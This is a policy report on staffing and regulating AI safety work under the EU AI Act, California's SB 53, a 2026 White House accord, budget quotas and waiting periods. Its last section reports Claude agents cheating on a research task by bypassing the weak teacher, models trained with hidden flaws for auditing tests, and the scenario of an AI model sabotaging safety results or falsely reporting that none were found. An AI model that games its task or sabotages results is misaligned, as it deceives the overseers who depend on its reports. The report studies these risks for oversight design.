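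### Training and human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act also covers the far larger number of organisations that only use AI. Article 4 originally required suppliers and users to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate AI for them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

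The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, revised the AI literacy duty rather than removing it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The package took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

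The change makes compliance easier to prove but less informative, because proof that an employer ran a course reveals little about whether its staff can spot a wrong answer. In the large phishing trial, lessons improved employees' results by an average of only 1.7%.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Few staffing rules mention authority. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in Pakistan who had learned to evaluate AI output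 critically still did worse when it contained errors.

Article 14 also covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems and gave the EU AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028. Even then, the rules will generally not cover someone at a frontier company who checks alerts about a research agent, because that agent is not legally a high-risk system.

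### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, respond to incidents and maintain "internal governance practices" that put these measures into effect.

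SB 53 requires no minimum number of staff and no particular qualifications. It does define a group of safety employees, because it gives its strongest whistleblower protections to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A full-time tester clearly qualifies, but an engineer who runs a safety check twice a year between product tasks might have to argue that they do. This uncertainty is a disadvantage of distributed staffing.

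The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. If a developer claimed to have 50 people testing for biological risks but had only five, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Hiring the other 45 would cost far more, about $18 million a year if each employee costs $400,000. The developer can also avoid the risk of a penalty for a false headcount by not publishing one.

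### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

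- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that verifies the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The internal team's job in this design is closer to auditing than to research or testing. A company with hundreds of safety staff might still need a new team, because people who build a filter should not be the only ones checking it.

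The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then, they will also announce a process for putting the controls in place, and they must have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk controls both companies.

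The wording on the board is weaker, since each company "will aim" to convene a board committee by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first findings a year later.

The accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, so Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with its four assessors would probably meet its terms. xAI may have more to do, given the reported size of its safety staff in 2025. If all six companies want thorough reviews at once, there may not be enough qualified people to do them.

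The pledge is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also describe the commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later, according to Mascellino.

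### Telling real capacity from a team on paper

A company can quickly create a safety team by changing its organisation chart. A regulator therefore needs records of what the team has done, as well as a list of its members, to judge whether it can do its work.

Staff numbers are still a sensible place for a regulator to start. Australia's eSafety Commissioner used them to expose the cuts at X. Some of X's first answers were wrong, so a regulator should compare these figures with payroll data. It should also ask how many hours people spend on safety, whether they have product duties and how long they have been in the job.

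Companies that sign the EU code must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards, and must track the key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can show these records to the AI Office on request. The text of these duties on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not mention headcounts or hours. The AI Office could ask for staffing figures to check that resources are "appropriate", but a company that never collected them would have to reconstruct them.

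A regulator could look for signs that a safety team was rushed by comparing when testers received a model, when they finished and when executives decided to release it. If reviews of very different models all end the day before launch, the launch date is probably determining how long they take. Carpenter and colleagues found a similar sign of pressure at the FDA, where drug approvals bunched up just before the agency's deadlines.

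Records should also show whether anyone used the safeguards. Uber's test cars had cameras, but managers rarely watched the video, and an inspector who checked only for cameras would have found nothing wrong. At an AI company, such records would include alerts that nobody opened, optional expert tests that the team kept skipping, and objections that changed a release.

The most direct check is a drill. Suppose a regulator hides ten known faults in a team's normal work and expects it to catch at least six. A capable team that catches 80% of such faults would pass about 97% of the time, while a weak team that catches 30% would pass about 5%. The faults would have to look real, and testers could not know which week the drill was in. A drill can't test whether executives would act on a true finding, so the regulator would have to check that by looking at past decisions.

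Employees already know much about how safety work is resourced. The EU code lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A regulator could run the survey itself and ask whether staff have enough time to finish their tests. Their answers would be subjective, but a company would struggle to explain why most of its testers had answered no.

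All these checks take skilled staff. A regulator with too few of them may have to settle for the organisation chart.

### Spending a third of research budgets on safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and argued that the problem was large enough to deserve funding comparable to the funding for making AI more capable.

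Requiring developers to spend a share of their research budget on safety has an advantage over requiring a fixed sum, because safety spending then grows with the budget. Under a fixed sum, a developer could double its research budget without spending more on the safety work that is supposed to keep that research in check.

A company could meet the quota without doing any new work by relabelling existing work as safety. The invented company in the table reaches one-third by gradually widening what it counts as safety.

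| Work that the company counts as safety | Share of research budget | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling advanced models | 3% | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, filters and monitoring | 6% | 9% |
| Protecting its models and networks from attackers | 5% | 14% |
| Training models to make up fewer facts | 9% | 23% |
| Training models to follow instructions | 11% | 34% |

The company could defend counting every row as safety work. Invented facts can hurt people who rely on them, and a model that ignores instructions is misaligned in the most basic sense. But customers also want a model that is accurate and does what they ask, so the company would have paid for the last two rows anyway. It could also shrink the total research budget by reclassifying its largest training runs as infrastructure. The dispute over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge began with similar gaps in the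 definition.

A regulator could make relabelling harder by fixing the list of eligible work in advance and requiring companies to recalculate earlier years whenever the list changes. If a company's reported safety spending rose from 9% to 34% in a year, but the earlier year also came to 34% under the new list, the recalculation would show that only the label had changed. Work with both safety and commercial value would still cause disputes, so companies could report it separately and leave it out of the quota.

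A more basic objection is that the field could not absorb the money. If the quota applied to staff, the four companies in Olson's count would need about 3,700 safety employees instead of 373, and there aren't enough senior people to supervise them. But much of an AI research budget pays for compute, and safety work such as monitoring can use a lot of it. Companies could phase in the quota over several years and spend much of the early money on compute. They might waste some of the money, but they also spend heavily on capability experiments that fail, and few people see that as a reason to stop experimenting.

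Public funders could adopt the proposal more easily than companies could. These funders usually publish each grant and its purpose, so outsiders can check what the money paid for.

### Buying time

Other proposals try to give safety staff more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would make frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

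The wait gives testers time to find flaws in a model before a company's researchers rely on it to write code and design experiments. After that, a flaw can affect the model's successor. For example, if a hidden ability takes testers two months to find, on average, a longer wait makes them more likely to find it before researchers start relying on the model.

| Time before the model goes to work | Chance of finding the hidden ability first |
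|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 21% |
| 28 days (about 20 business days, the EU code's example) | 37% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 90 days | 78% |

The gains get smaller as the wait gets longer, and even a 90-day wait would miss more than a fifth of such abilities. The calculation also assumes that staff spend the whole period looking for them. If managers move staff to the next product launch, the company can complete the wait and still learn very little, so a rule should specify what work has to happen during the wait.

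The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals may not. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a national law can't bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably small because other developers keep training and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay.

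That estimate is strong evidence that one company's pause does little to slow the whole field, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff do with the six weeks. If they fix a leak in a test environment before the training run instead of halfway through it, they may prevent an incident, even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities on almost the same date. Outsiders would need a list of the work completed during the delay to judge whether it was worthwhile.

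A legally required wait would also need a definition of "much stronger". If the wait applied to any model at least 40% better than the one before, a company could make four improvements of 10% each and end up 46% ahead without triggering it. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

### Staffing ratios and published numbers

A staffing ratio would tie the number of safety employees to the amount of work, as nurse ratios already do in hospitals. California, for example, requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. McHugh and colleagues (2021, The Lancet) studied 27 hospitals in Queensland, Australia, that became subject to a ratio in 2016. The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by about 11% in those hospitals but did not fall in 28 comparison hospitals. Minimum staffing can therefore save lives in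 a profession where staff are licensed and do broadly similar tasks.

AI safety tasks vary in size and frequency. Consider a hypothetical company that has four major releases a year, each needing six person-months of review, and 60 small ones needing a week each. If each reviewer has eight months a year for reviews, the company needs about five reviewers. Its monitoring software also flags 50 cases a day for human review, seven days a week. At ten cases per person per day, that takes seven full-time staff working five days a week, for a total of 12.

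The next year, the company doubles its releases, and the number of flagged cases rises tenfold because it runs far more agents. It now needs about ten reviewers and 70 monitoring staff. A ratio based only on releases would have required just five of the 68 additional people it needs. The company would need separate ratios for reviewing and monitoring, as hospitals have for different wards.

The best objection to ratios is that they count people without measuring their skill. A company could meet its target by hiring graduates, even though experience can help people catch AI errors. Very experienced radiologists, for example, resisted wrong AI suggestions far better than inexperienced ones. The company could also bundle ten features into one release so that they count as one. And if better software cut the flagged cases from 500 a day to 50, a rigid ratio might make the company keep dozens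 of people with little to do. A regulator would have to update the ratios often, perhaps every six months at the current pace of AI progress.

Publishing numbers would be more flexible. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes very large online platforms disclose how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. A similar rule for frontier developers could cover:

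- full-time equivalents for each kind of safety work, and how many of those people also have product duties
- major releases and serious alerts handled per full-time equivalent
- the median time testers had with each model, and how many planned tests they finished before the release decision
- staff turnover and the number of posts vacant for more than six months

Public figures on safety teams would let outsiders notice a shrinking team before a scandal. They would also give companies with strong teams some credit for what they spend. But managers might improve the figures instead of the work, for instance by dropping difficult tests so that the team can finish more easy ones. Detailed staffing data could also help attackers, for example by showing that nobody on the night shift understands biology. Companies could publish totals and give the sensitive details to a regulator.

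Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. X's safety cuts were public in early 2024, nearly two years before the Grok images appeared. A rule could require a company whose review times double to explain the increase to its board's safety committee, or to postpone its next major release until review times return to their previous level.

### AI systems as safety staff

If AI creates more safety work than people can do, AI systems could do some of it. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and by 2025 companies were testing early versions of the idea. A company can run a thousand copies of a capable model as soon as it has the compute, whereas training a senior researcher takes years.

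Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested AI investigators on a model the company had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single investigator identified the flaw in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. The improvement came from using more compute, which is easier to add than expert staff.

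*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The score ran from 0 (the strong model did no better than its weak teacher) to 1 (it reached its full ability). Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

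The result shows that AI can make fast progress on a safety problem that has a clear score. But Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried the best method on one of its production models. Some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it, bypassing the weak teacher. People caught these tricks, but they had only nine agents to watch. More capable models have come out since, and both the research and the tricks have probably become more sophisticated.

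Human review becomes the bottleneck when AI produces results faster than people can check them. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,000 safety results a month, and human staff have time to check 50. If 100 of the results are wrong, a random check will find about five of them. The staff can estimate the error rate reasonably well, but the company still relies on about 95 wrong results without knowing which they are.

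Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch. If a model corrupted a single result out of the 1,000, a random check of 50 would have a 5% chance of including it. Staff would need to check 900 to have a 90% chance. A second AI checker would help if it made different mistakes, but two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors.

The difficulty of checking an AI tester's work depends heavily on the task. If the tester reports a trick that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a person can check it by running the trick, but a report that no such trick was found can't be confirmed without repeating much of the search. AI systems can therefore take over much of the work of finding faults. Letting them decide that a model has none is riskier, because a careless or dishonest tester would also report finding none.

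Some reports that find no problems are easier to verify than others. For certain software, an AI system can write a mathematical proof that a program never takes a specific forbidden action, and a simple, trusted program can check every step. People then only have to judge whether the proven statement covers the danger they care about. Nobody can yet write a mathematical statement of "this model will not deceive its users" for an AI system to prove.

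A company that uses AI systems to do safety work will need fewer people to run routine tests and more people who can design checks, investigate suspicious results and decide when there is too little evidence to justify a release. These tasks mostly require senior staff, who are already the hardest to hire.
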